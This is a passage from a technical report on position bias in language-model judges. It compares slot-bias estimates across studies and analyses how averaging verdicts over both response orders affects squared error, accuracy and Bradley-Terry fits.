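In the same study's tournament format, a judge compared every pair of responses to a prompt once, and each response's score was its average chance of winning. The schedule wasn't balanced, because the program showed the two responses in each pair in the order the dataset listed them. The response at the top of the list was therefore always in the first slot, and the one at the bottom was always in the second.

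With four responses and a constant slot bias b, the effect is easy to work out. The top response gains b in each of its three comparisons. The next one is first twice and second once, so it gains b/3 on average. The third response loses b/3 on average and the last one loses b. For Nemotron, with b = 0.89, the top response would have an average lead of 1.78 points over the bottom one on a scale that runs from −2 to 2, before the judge's view of their quality counts at all. (The tournament converts margins to probabilities before averaging them, so the actual scores differ somewhat.)

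Listing order had almost no correlation with quality as scored by GPT-4 (0.05), so without position bias, each of the four positions would have about 25% of the winners. In prompts with four candidates, Nemotron selected the first-listed response 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek selected the last-listed response 44.6% of the time. DeepSeek's average slot bias was a modest −0.33, but it had a large effect because it favored the last-listed response in all three of its comparisons.

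This made the selections worse, as measured by GPT-4's scores. Nemotron's tournament winner was among GPT-4's top-rated responses for 37.8% of prompts, barely above the 35.7% expected from a random choice. When Nemotron instead rated each response separately from 0 to 100, its top choice was among them for 53.7% of prompts. For DeepSeek, the figures were 54.4% with the tournament and 60.7% with separate ratings. Slot bias probably explains only part of these gaps, since the two formats differ in other ways.

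The evidence that this damage reached the trained models is weaker. Gondara and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on data that DeepSeek had selected, and no judging format was reliably better than another. When they kept half of the data, the tournament's selections still beat random ones according to three of four evaluation judges. They did not train a model on Nemotron's selections, where the slots had a much larger effect.

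### Position coefficients for 15 judges

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* gives comparable estimates for a wider range of models. The researchers made sets of 30 answers to factual questions by combining true and false statements, so they knew how good each answer was. They also added empty elaboration to some answers to test for a preference for length. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, for 870 verdicts per set. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a constant, measured in log-odds, for the answer shown first.

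The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the chance that the first of two equally attractive answers wins.

| Judge | Sets of answers | Position coefficient | First slot wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | +1.74 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +1.42 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +1.36 | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +1.18 | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.08 | 75% |
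| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.95 | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.32 | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | +0.05 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | +0.01 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | −0.08 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | −0.31 | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | −0.84 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | −1.30 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | −2.40 | 8% |

Neither a model's developer nor its capability predicts its coefficient. DeepSeek's models include those with the highest and lowest coefficients, and two close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 clearly favored the first slot, yet the scores fitted to their verdicts identified the five best answers in every set. The scores fitted to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts did too, and that model had almost no slot preference.

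A judge with a large coefficient can still rank answers accurately, because the judges saw every pair in both orders and so no answer gained from its position. We also can't tell from the table which judges flip their verdicts most often, since that also depends on the gaps between the answers' scores.

The samples are also small for some of the most capable models. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged only one set of answers, so another set might give a noticeably different coefficient. Because the statistical model has only one constant per judge, if a judge favored the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, those preferences would cancel in these estimates, as they did for judge Q.

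### Why does Claude Haiku 4.5 look unbiased in one study and not in another?

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a coefficient of +0.05 in that study, but in *BayesJudge* it had one of the strongest position biases measured recently. That paper had three judges compare 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders at temperature 0. Swapping the order changed Haiku's verdict on 908 pairs, usually because it picked whichever summary came second.

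The two studies report position bias in different units. *BayesJudge* adds its bias term to one response's score and subtracts it from the other's, so the log-odds shift by twice the reported value. Doubling its estimates makes them comparable to the other study's.

| Judge | Factual answers | News summaries (doubled) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | −1.14 |
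| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | −4.70 |

The other two judges behaved similarly in both studies. A mistake in the sign or the units would have affected all three, as would a general tendency for judges to favour the second slot when comparing news summaries. Chance is also an implausible cause, because Haiku gave 2,610 verdicts in one study and 2,000 in the other. Something about the second set-up must have affected Haiku in particular.

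The set-ups differed in at least three ways. The summaries came with a full news article, while the factual answers were short lists of statements. Judges could declare a tie between summaries but had to choose between factual answers. The summaries may also have been harder to tell apart, because some of the factual answers contained plain errors, while summaries of the same article can differ in subtler ways.

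The summary prompt also labelled the responses "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" and told the judge to output only a letter. If Haiku tends to write "B" when it has no clear preference, the result would look the same as a preference for the second slot. The renaming test by Zheng and colleagues showed a similar effect in Claude-v1. Neither study of Haiku varied these features separately, so the cause is still unknown. Running Haiku on the same summaries with different labels, and again without the tie option, would test two of the possibilities.

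GPT-4o-mini favoured the second slot in two studies, on the factual answers and on the summaries, but it favoured the first slot in the study described next, which used other prompts and responses. A judge's measured position bias therefore depends on the prompt and the task as well as the judge.

### Differences between criteria and languages

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, the judge had to say in a single reply which response was better, or declare a tie, on each of five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The judges then repeated the test with the responses in the opposite order.

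Their position score codes a choice of the first slot as +1, a choice of the second as −1 and a tie as 0, then averages over both orders, which gives exactly the average slot bias. They also report how often a judge picked the same slot both times and how often its verdict stayed the same. The last column shows the root-mean-square of s, calculated from these shares. A pair adds 1 to the sum of squares if the judge picks the same slot twice, and a quarter if it chooses a response in one order and declares a tie in the other.

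| Judge | Average slot bias | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Same verdict | Root-mean-square of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.30 | 34.0% | 7.5% | 43.7% | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.24 | 21.9% | 3.6% | 55.2% | 0.55 |
| Phi-4-mini | +0.23 | 18.8% | 4.3% | 41.9% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.19 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% | 0.44 |
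| GPT-4o-mini | +0.16 | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.13 | 8.5% | 3.5% | 63.8% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.01 | 3.9% | 4.0% | 78.0% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.01 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% | 0.31 |

Four judges have an average within 0.01 of zero, but their consistency varies widely. When the answers were swapped, Qwen3-32B changed its verdict on 31.9% of comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4 on 12.6%. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 are real examples of judge Q, since they chose the first slot in both orders on some pairs and the second slot in both orders on about as many others.

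This pattern suggests that their slot preferences vary from pair to pair, but noise could also produce it. A judge with unstable verdicts and no slot preference would still pick the same slot twice on some pairs, the first slot as often as the second. Mikhailov and colleagues collected only one reply per prompt, so the noise can't be subtracted, and the figures in the last column are upper estimates. The evidence for varying preferences is somewhat better for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because it also picked the first slot twice on some pairs and the second slot twice on others in *BayesJudge*, where the temperature was 0.

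The differences between criteria are harder to attribute to noise. Averaged over the judges, the slot bias was +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.01. The judges gave both verdicts in the same reply, about the same two texts in the same slots. Noise would make both averages less precise but would not create a systematic difference between them, so the strength of a slot preference must depend partly on the criterion being judged.

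| Criterion | Average slot bias | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | +0.20 | 17.9% | 2.9% |
| Safety | +0.17 | 14.3% | 1.9% |
| Truthfulness | +0.14 | 13.1% | 2.4% |
| Overall quality | +0.12 | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Naturalness | +0.06 | 13.2% | 8.6% |

Naturalness has the smallest average partly because the judges more often picked the second slot in both orders, which cancels some of their preference for the first. On safety, human annotators declared a tie in 94.6% of cases, but the judges picked the first slot in both orders on 14.3% of comparisons. The judges therefore often chose a winner by position where people mostly saw no difference.

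The bias also differed between languages, from +0.21 in English and +0.20 in Norwegian and Spanish to +0.11 in Urdu, +0.09 in French, +0.08 in Yoruba and +0.07 in Hindi. Language itself may not be the cause, because the English part of the benchmark has more instructions, includes summaries and uses responses from older models. The weaker judges also often failed to give a usable verdict in some languages. Only 1.9% of Phi-4-mini's verdicts in Yoruba were usable. Since the average covers only comparisons with usable verdicts in both orders, the judges with the strongest biases may count for less in some languages than in others.

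The human labels in this benchmark show why each pair needs to be judged in both orders. Excluding ties, the annotators preferred response A to response B in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. The annotators might have had a position bias, or the responses labelled A might have been better. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so the data can't separate these explanations.

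### Frontier judges on nearly identical responses

More capable judges were more consistent in that study, but a harder test can still make them inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of responses that differ mainly in where an advertisement appears. In each of 258 conversations, the same advertisement was placed before, early in, late in or after the chatbot's answer. These four placements give six pairs per conversation. Each pair had two versions, one with the advertisement labelled as sponsored and one without the label, for 3,096 pairs in all.

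Eight judges answered six questions about each pair, including which response reads more naturally, which advertisement they would be more likely to click and which response they prefer overall. The researchers ran the whole test once in each order. Their *swap error* is the share of verdicts in which the preferred response changes when the order is reversed, including changes to or from a tie. The table gives the results for labelled advertisements.

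| Judge | Overall preference | Likelihood of clicking | Mean of six questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13.1% | 51.6% | 21.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 18.3% | 43.6% | 23.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 14.6% | 46.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.1% | 43.6% | 29.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33.0% | 30.9% | 31.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 31.7% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.6% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

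Without the label, the mean over all eight judges rose from 28.9% to 33.9%. These figures are high for frontier models, but they don't show that the models have strong slot preferences. Moving one advertisement changes little about a response, so |a| is probably small on most pairs, and a slight slot preference or a little noise is enough to change the verdict. With one run per order, there is also no way to tell how many verdicts would have changed on a rerun in the same order.

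DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest swap error here, although its position coefficient on the factual answers was +0.01, the smallest of the 15 judges. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ, but neither figure alone would have been a safe basis for choosing it as a judge.

Ai and colleagues also measured the direction of the bias for overall preference, by adding a term for presentation order to a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. Most of the judges favoured the second slot, while Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first. GPT-5.4 was the only judge whose intervals for the order term included zero both when the advertisement had a label and when it didn't. Swapping the order still changed 13.1% of its overall preference verdicts with the label and 23.3% without it.

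In SAGE, the suite of 650 questions in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 25% to 76% of verdicts changed. These changes include wins that became ties, so the figures aren't comparable with rates of order flips, which count only changes of winner.

GPT-5.4's position bias varied more between questions than position bias varied between judges. Swapping the order changed 12.7% of its verdicts on naturalness and 51.6% of its verdicts on clicking, even though it answered all six questions about a pair in one reply. The clicking question asked judges to imagine which of two advertisements for the same product they would click. Anyone who uses one judge for several questions would need to measure its position bias separately for each.

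## What does averaging over both orders remove, and does it matter what is averaged?

Swap averaging replaces the judge's margin f(x, y) with its antisymmetric part, a(x, y). Reversing the order of the two responses gives −a(x, y), which means the same winner and the same strength of preference. The averaged preference is therefore exactly independent of order on every pair.

This holds for any judge, even one whose slot preference is very strong or changes direction from pair to pair, and it doesn't require a model of the bias. If the judge samples its words at random, a second pair of runs may give a different average, but the expected average doesn't depend on which response comes first in the data. In Gondara and colleagues' tournaments, for example, swap averaging would have stopped a response from gaining points because of its position in the dataset's list.

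Verdicts can be independent of order without being accurate, as when a program declares every pair a tie. Whether averaging brings the verdicts closer to the truth depends on how one measures the error.

### The gain in squared error

Let t(x, y) be the true preference for x over y, on the same scale as the judge's margins. Suppose that t changes sign when the responses trade places, as a true preference should, and that each pair is equally likely to appear in either order. Then

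mean of (f − t)² = mean of (a − t)² + mean of s².

The proof takes one pair at a time. Let e = a(x, y) − t(x, y), the error of the averaged preference. When x comes first, the judge's error is e + s. When y comes first, a and t both change sign but s does not, so the error is −e + s. The two squared errors are e² + 2es + s² and e² − 2es + s², and their mean is e² + s².

The judge from the earlier example has margins f(x, y) = 2 and f(y, x) = 1, so a is 0.5 and s is 1.5. If the true preference for x is 1, the judge is off by 1 when x comes first and by 2 when y comes first, for a mean squared error of 2.5. The averaged preference is off by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. Averaging therefore reduces the squared error by 2.25, which is s².

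The guarantee covers the mean squared error over the two orders, so averaging can still make a single verdict worse. If the true preference were 2, the judge would be exactly right with x first and off by 3 with y first. The averaged verdict would be off by 1.5, which is worse than the x-first verdict, but its squared error would be 2.25, compared with a mean of 4.5 for the two original verdicts.

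Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved this result for a much wider class of symmetries, including rotations and reflections. They average a model's predictions over all the transformations that should leave the answer unchanged or change it in a known way. Here there are only two transformations, keeping the responses in their original order and swapping them. Their terms can mislead readers used to pairwise judging, because they call what averaging keeps "symmetric" and what it removes "anti-symmetric". Swapping the responses should reverse the sign of the margin, so their anti-symmetric part is s, which this report calls the symmetric part.

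The same proof shows that swap averaging gives the order-independent verdicts closest to the judge's own, measured by mean squared difference. If any other order-independent preference h replaces t, the mean of (f − h)² equals the mean of (a − h)² plus the mean of s². The second term doesn't depend on h, so the sum is smallest when h equals a.

### When the guarantee fails

Both assumptions can fail in practice. The first, which concerns the labels used as the truth, fails when human raters have a slot preference of their own. Elesedy and Zaidi allow noisy labels, provided that the noise averages to zero and is independent of the input, and a slot preference is not noise of this kind. If the raters' preference on a pair is l, averaging reduces the squared error by s² − 2sl instead of s². Averaging therefore increases the error when the raters favor the same slot as the judge and do so more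 than half as strongly.

The second assumption, that both orders are equally likely, fails in some well-known test data. CALM, a benchmark for biases in AI judges, always shows the better response first. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, point out that a judge that favors the first slot would look accurate on such data. They shuffled the order so that the better response came first in half the items. Without the shuffle, a judge that always picked the first slot would score 100%, and swap averaging would appear to make it worse by cutting its score to 50%.

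In a similar case from physics, Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, averaged the predictions of trained simulation models over rotations, reflections and shifts. This often reduced the error without retraining. It didn't help on a dataset of shearing fluids, where the equations were symmetric but the starting conditions weren't.

### How large is the gain for real judges?

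The theorem shows that averaging removes squared error equal to the mean of s², which is the square of the root-mean-square of s. For the judges that Gondara and colleagues tested, the earlier estimates give a mean s² of about 1.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2.1 for Nemotron. Averaging would reduce these judges' squared error by those amounts against any set of true preferences, as long as both orders were equally common.

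Even with this large gain, Nemotron isn't a good judge, because its averaged preferences barely tracked GPT-4's scores. When a judge's preferences carry so little information, declaring every pair a tie may reduce the squared error more than averaging does.

Part of the measured gain also comes from having two verdicts instead of one. Suppose again that each run adds independent noise with variance v. The expected squared errors on a pair are then:

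| Method | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| One run in a random order | e² + s² + v |
| Two runs in the same random order | e² + s² + v/2 |
| One run in each order | e² + v/2 |

Using both orders instead of repeating one therefore gains exactly s² with the same number of judge calls. Wang, Li and colleagues compared these two options in 2023, but they measured accuracy, for which no such rule exists.

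### Accuracy carries no guarantee

Accuracy measures only whether the judge picked the right winner. If each verdict picks one of the two responses and a tie earns half a point, as is common, averaging over both orders gives the same expected accuracy on every pair as a single verdict with the order chosen at random. When the judge picks the same response in both orders, averaging changes nothing. When it picks a different response in each order, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so a single verdict earns half a point on average, the same as the tie that averaging produces.

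Averaging does reduce the squared error on those flips. If a verdict counts as 1 when it picks the better response and 0 when it picks the worse one, a flip has a squared error of 0 in one order and 1 in the other, or 0.5 on average. Averaging the two verdicts gives a tie, which counts as 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25.

The effect of averaging on accuracy depends on how ties are scored. If ties earn no credit, averaging lowers accuracy by half the flip rate. If the evaluation leaves ties out, accuracy usually rises because this removes the pairs on which the judge contradicted itself.

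With graded margins, averaging can pick a winner on a pair that flips, because a is usually not exactly zero. Let F be the flip rate and q the share of flipped pairs on which the averaged preference picks the right response. Pairs that don't flip keep their winner, and a flipped pair goes from half a point on average to q. The change in accuracy is therefore

F × (q − 1/2).

If 30 of 100 pairs flip, accuracy rises by 5 points when the averaged preference is right on 20 of them and falls by 5 points when it is right on only 10. The theorem guarantees a lower squared error in both cases, because squared error penalizes a confident mistake more than a slight one.

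### Experiments with verdict probabilities

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested both outcomes on real judges. They showed each pair to the judge in both orders and recorded the probabilities of the possible verdicts. One method took the most likely verdict in each order and combined the two, so a verdict that flipped with the order became a tie. The other method averaged the probabilities first and then picked a winner. Ties earned half a point.

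The table shows results on two parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better response is known. "Chat" has 358 pairs and "Chat Hard" has 456. The judges explained their reasoning, then chose either the first response or the second. Prometheus-2-7B is an open model specialised in judging.

| Judge | Chat: verdicts combined | Chat: probabilities averaged | Chat Hard: verdicts combined | Chat Hard: probabilities averaged |
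|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.9% | 96.2% | 76.4% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | 90.5% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 79.5% | 51.0% | 39.3% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 55.6% | 90.5% | 51.0% | 44.3% |

If ties count as half a point, combining the two-valued verdicts from both orders gives the same accuracy as a single verdict in random order, so each pair of columns shows how much averaging the probabilities changes accuracy. On Chat, averaging them raised accuracy by 28.5 points for Mistral-7B and 34.9 for Prometheus. On Chat Hard, it lowered accuracy by 11.7 and 6.7 points, respectively.

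Averaging can raise accuracy by at most half the flip rate, so leaving aside any unusable replies, Mistral must have flipped on at least 57% of the Chat pairs and Prometheus on at least about 70%. Their single verdicts depended mostly on the order of the responses, which kept their accuracy near 50% on both sets. Averaging revealed their preferences between the responses, which were usually right on the easier pairs and usually wrong on the harder ones.

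GPT-4o gained almost nothing because its verdict flips less often and because, after writing an explanation, it puts nearly all the probability on one response, even when swapping the order changes which one. Averaging the two orders then gives roughly a tie, with little indication of which response the judge prefers. On RewardBench pairs, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.002 with an explanation and 0.065 without one.

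### Combining before or after choosing a verdict

The researchers also let the judges declare a tie, and varied whether they combined the two orders before or after picking a verdict. Suppose that with x first, the judge gives probabilities of 0.90 that x is better, 0.05 that they tie and 0.05 that y is better. With y first, it gives 0.35 for x, 0.10 for a tie and 0.55 for y. The most likely verdict is x in the first order and y in the second, so combining the verdicts gives a tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.625 for x, 0.075 for a tie and 0.30 for y, so x wins.

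| Judge | Method | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench squared error | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Likeliest verdict in each order, then combine | 56.7% | 0.240 | 57.5% | 0.192 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average probabilities, then likeliest verdict | 73.1% | 0.265 | 78.1% | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average probabilities, then mean verdict | 73.2% | 0.222 | 78.1% | 0.155 |
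| GPT-4o | Likeliest verdict in each order, then combine | 88.1% | 0.099 | 86.1% | 0.139 |
| GPT-4o | Average probabilities, then likeliest verdict | 88.4% | 0.112 | 86.5% | 0.154 |
| GPT-4o | Average probabilities, then mean verdict | 88.9% | 0.098 | 86.6% | 0.132 |

For Llama, averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy by 16.4 points on RewardBench and 20.6 on MT-Bench. When the two orders agree, combining them before or after choosing a verdict gives the same result, so the gain must come from the pairs on which they conflict. Wang, Zhang and Choi conclude that the strength of the two conflicting preferences is still informative.

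The same step made the squared error worse because it replaced ties with winners. A tie has a squared error of 0.25, while a declared winner has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Declaring a winner therefore improves accuracy if the choice is right more than half the time, but it improves squared error only if the choice is right more than three quarters of the time.

The two changes in the table give a rough estimate of how often the new winner was right. If every change was from a tie to a winner, about 76% of Llama's comparisons on RewardBench changed, and the new winner was right in about 72% of those. Under the same assumption, about 6% of GPT-4o's comparisons changed, and the new winner was right in only 55% of those. Llama, the weaker judge, had more to gain from its probabilities because position had decided most of its verdicts.

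Using the mean verdict instead of the most likely one avoids the trade-off, because it keeps the higher accuracy while still showing a slight preference as slight. With means, it hardly matters whether the two orders are combined before or after taking the mean. Taking the mean in each order first gave Llama the same accuracy on RewardBench, 73.2%, and a slightly lower squared error, 0.207. Plain means would give identical results either way, but the researchers rescaled each mean according to how uncertain the judge was, which caused the small difference.

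Averaging probabilities also made the preferences more consistent across several responses. With two options, Llama's preferences broke transitivity on 23.4% of triplets of MT-Bench responses when its verdicts were combined, and on 4.0% when its probabilities were averaged. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 2.6% to 0.7%. Some of this improvement comes from fewer ties. The test counts a violation if x beats y and y ties with z but x doesn't beat z, and a judge that often flips produces many such cases.

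Leaving out the judge's explanation kept more of its uncertainty in the probabilities, but this helped only GPT-4o. With averaged probabilities and two options, GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.6% to 90.5%, while Llama's fell from 74.2% to 68.6%. Llama, the smaller judge, lost more from judging without reasoning than it gained from finer-grained probabilities.

### Probabilities or log-odds?

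The squared-error theorem holds both for probabilities measured from one half and for log-odds, so it doesn't determine which to average. *DIAL* compares the two for a judge with a constant slot bias b in log-odds.

Let d be the score difference, r(x) − r(y), and let b be the position bias. The judge's log-odds for x are d + b when x comes first and d − b when it comes second. Averaging the two log-odds cancels b and leaves exactly d.

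Averaging probabilities, unlike averaging log-odds, doesn't fully remove the effect of slot bias. If the score difference is 1 and the slot bias is 2, the log-odds for x are 3 in the first slot and −1 in the second, which correspond to probabilities of 0.953 and 0.269. Their average is 0.611, whereas log-odds of 1, with no slot bias, would give 0.731. The average still favors the right winner, but it is only about half as far above 0.5, so the preference looks weaker than it is.

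The theorem still holds here. A single verdict in random order has a mean squared error of 0.131 relative to 0.731, and averaging the probabilities removes 0.117 of it. The slot bias also causes the remaining 0.014, which averaging the log-odds would remove.

The general formula uses two quantities. D is the judge's net preference for the first slot when the responses are equally good, meaning the probability of picking the first minus that of picking the second. U is its net preference for x in the absence of slot bias. Averaging probabilities multiplies the preference, measured from one half, by

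(1 − D²) / (1 − U²D²).

This follows from the addition rule for the hyperbolic tangent. A probability with log-odds z equals (1 + tanh(z/2)) / 2, so U = tanh(d/2) and D = tanh(b/2). The net preference for x is (U + D) / (1 + UD) when x is in the first slot and (U − D) / (1 − UD) when it is in the second. The mean of the two is U(1 − D²) / (1 − U²D²). In the example, D is 0.76 and U is 0.46, so the factor multiplying U is 0.48. Averaging therefore reduces the preference for x from 0.231 above one half to 0.111 above one half.

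The factor is always positive, so the averaged probability is above one half exactly when the averaged log-odds are above zero. *DIAL* states this for a constant slot bias, but it holds for any judge on a single pair. The two verdicts' log-odds for the same response can always be written as a + s and a − s, so the same algebra applies with values of a and s specific to that pair. Averaging probabilities instead of log-odds can therefore change how strong one judge's preference on one pair appears, but not which response wins.

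### Why averaged probabilities don't fit a Bradley-Terry model

The shrinkage factor is 1 − D² for responses of nearly equal quality and approaches 1 for lopsided pairs, so the shrinkage is greatest when the responses are close. This unevenness breaks the additive rule of the Bradley-Terry model, which requires the log-odds for x over z to equal those for x over y plus those for y over z.

In this example, three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the judge has a slot bias of 2. The table shows the log-odds of the averaged probabilities.

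| Pair | True score difference | Averaged probability | Its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 | 0.611 | 0.45 |
| y and z | 1 | 0.611 | 0.45 |
| x and z | 2 | 0.741 | 1.05 |

The first two log-odds add up to 0.90, not 1.05, so no set of scores reproduces all three probabilities. *DIAL* proves that this happens for almost any choice of scores whenever the slot bias isn't zero and the comparisons include a triangle like this one.

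The misfit is small, though. Scores 0.5 apart instead of 1 would predict probabilities of 0.622, 0.622 and 0.731, each within about 0.012 of the averaged ones. A leaderboard fitted to one judge's averaged probabilities would therefore appear to fit well and usually rank the chatbots correctly, but the gaps between them would be about half their true size. *DIAL* notes that averaging can act roughly like rescaling the scores. When the slot bias is small, the loss grows with the square of the bias, so a mild slot preference has very little effect.

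### Comparing judges by their averaged win rates

The shrinkage matters more when a developer compares judges. The table shows hypothetical judges that all prefer x to y by a score difference of 1 but have different slot biases. The biases are the ones reported earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5's comes from the news summaries in *BayesJudge*, and the others come from *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* Without slot bias, each judge would give x a win probability of 73.1%.

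| Judge | Slot bias in log-odds | Averaged win probability for x | Share of preference left on nearly equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.35 | 72.6% | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 70.1% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | 65.7% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 58.3% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.70 | 51.0% | 4% |

Someone who saw only the averaged win rates might conclude that Llama can tell the two responses apart and Haiku can't, even though all five judges have the same underlying preference in this calculation.

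*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in real verdicts. It studies statistical models that give each judge a *sensitivity*, a number for how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality. Developers use such numbers to decide which judges to trust. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so the sensitivity fitted to its averaged verdicts would be about 36% of the true value when the responses are close in quality. On a dataset with 18 judges, swap averaging gave Llama 4 Scout a sensitivity only 54% as large as the one fitted with a term for position. For Gemma-3n-E4B, the figure was 71%.

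The same researchers tested the formula on held-out prompts. For 15 judges, they fitted the sensitivity with and without a term for position, and compared the ratio of the two estimates with 1 − D². The logarithms of that ratio and of 1 − D² had a correlation of 0.99. This confirms the size of the shrinkage, but it doesn't prove that slot bias adds a constant to the log-odds, because a judge that sometimes ignored the responses and picked the first slot would produce the same ratio on nearly equal pairs.

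On three of four datasets, adding the position term changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity. Among 20 judges on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, Mixtral-8x7B was the second least sensitive without the term and ranked 15th with it. A developer who dropped the least sensitive judges could therefore be discarding some because of a position bias that averaging was supposed to remove.

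When several judges are combined, the choice between averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities can change the winner. Suppose one judge has no slot bias and prefers y by 0.5 in log-odds, while another has a slot bias of 2 and prefers x by 1. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.25 in favour of x, so x wins. After swap averaging in probabilities, the first judge gives x 0.378 and the second gives it 0.611, for a mean of 0.494, so y wins narrowly. Averaging probabilities gives the second judge less weight because of its slot bias, regardless of how accurate its preferences are.

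### When log-odds are a poor choice

Log-odds require probabilities, which a judge that returns only a letter doesn't provide. Estimating them from repeated runs doesn't always help, because a judge that gives the same letter in every run has an estimated probability of 0 or 1, for which the log-odds are infinite.

Averaged log-odds also depend heavily on probabilities near 0 and 1. If a judge gives x a probability of 0.9999 in the first slot and 0.01 in the second, the averaged log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.91. Changing the first figure to 0.999 lowers that to 0.76. The average of the probabilities is about 0.50 in both cases. Few judges' probabilities are accurate enough for the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 to be meaningful, and judges that explain their reasoning first tend to produce extreme values.

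Averaging log-odds recovers the true preference exactly only if the slot bias acts on that scale. Suppose a judge ignores the responses half the time and picks the first slot, and otherwise prefers x with probability 0.731. It would choose x with probability 0.866 when x is in the first slot and 0.366 when x is in the second. Averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.658, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.616, so both understate the preference.

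The choice of scale has become more practical with *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models, and all were sensitive to the order of the answers, while the 2026 language-model judges in the same test hardly were. With a typed model's probabilities for both orders, a developer can average on either scale without running the model again and check which result agrees better with human labels.

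## When the two orders disagree, is the judge biased, undecided or noisy?

An averaged preference near zero can mean that the judge finds the two responses equally good, that a slot bias overrides a real preference, or that the verdicts vary at random between runs. The three invented judges below each compare x and y four times in each order and return only a letter. "A" means the response in the first slot.

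| Judge | Verdicts, x first | Verdicts, y first | Verdicts for x | Probability of "A", x first | Probability of "A", y first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | A A A A | A A A A | 4 of 8 | 99% | 93% |
| Undecided | A A A A | A A A A | 4 of 8 | 97% | 97% |
| Noisy | A B B A | B A A B | 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% |

Averaging the two orders gives a tie for all three judges. Repeated runs identify the noisy judge, but the biased and undecided judges return the same letters as each other and differ only in their probabilities. The biased judge's antisymmetric part is 1.0 in log-odds, so without a slot bias it would choose x about 73% of the time. The undecided judge has no preference between the responses and answers "A" by default.

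A tie is the right result for an undecided judge but not for a biased one. The causes can also overlap, since a judge with no preference might answer at random instead of always giving the same letter.

### The case for indifference

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that flips express indifference. The researchers asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option to declare a tie. The researchers pooled the answers from both orders, sampling ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 in most experiments.

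They then fitted a utility model, which gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

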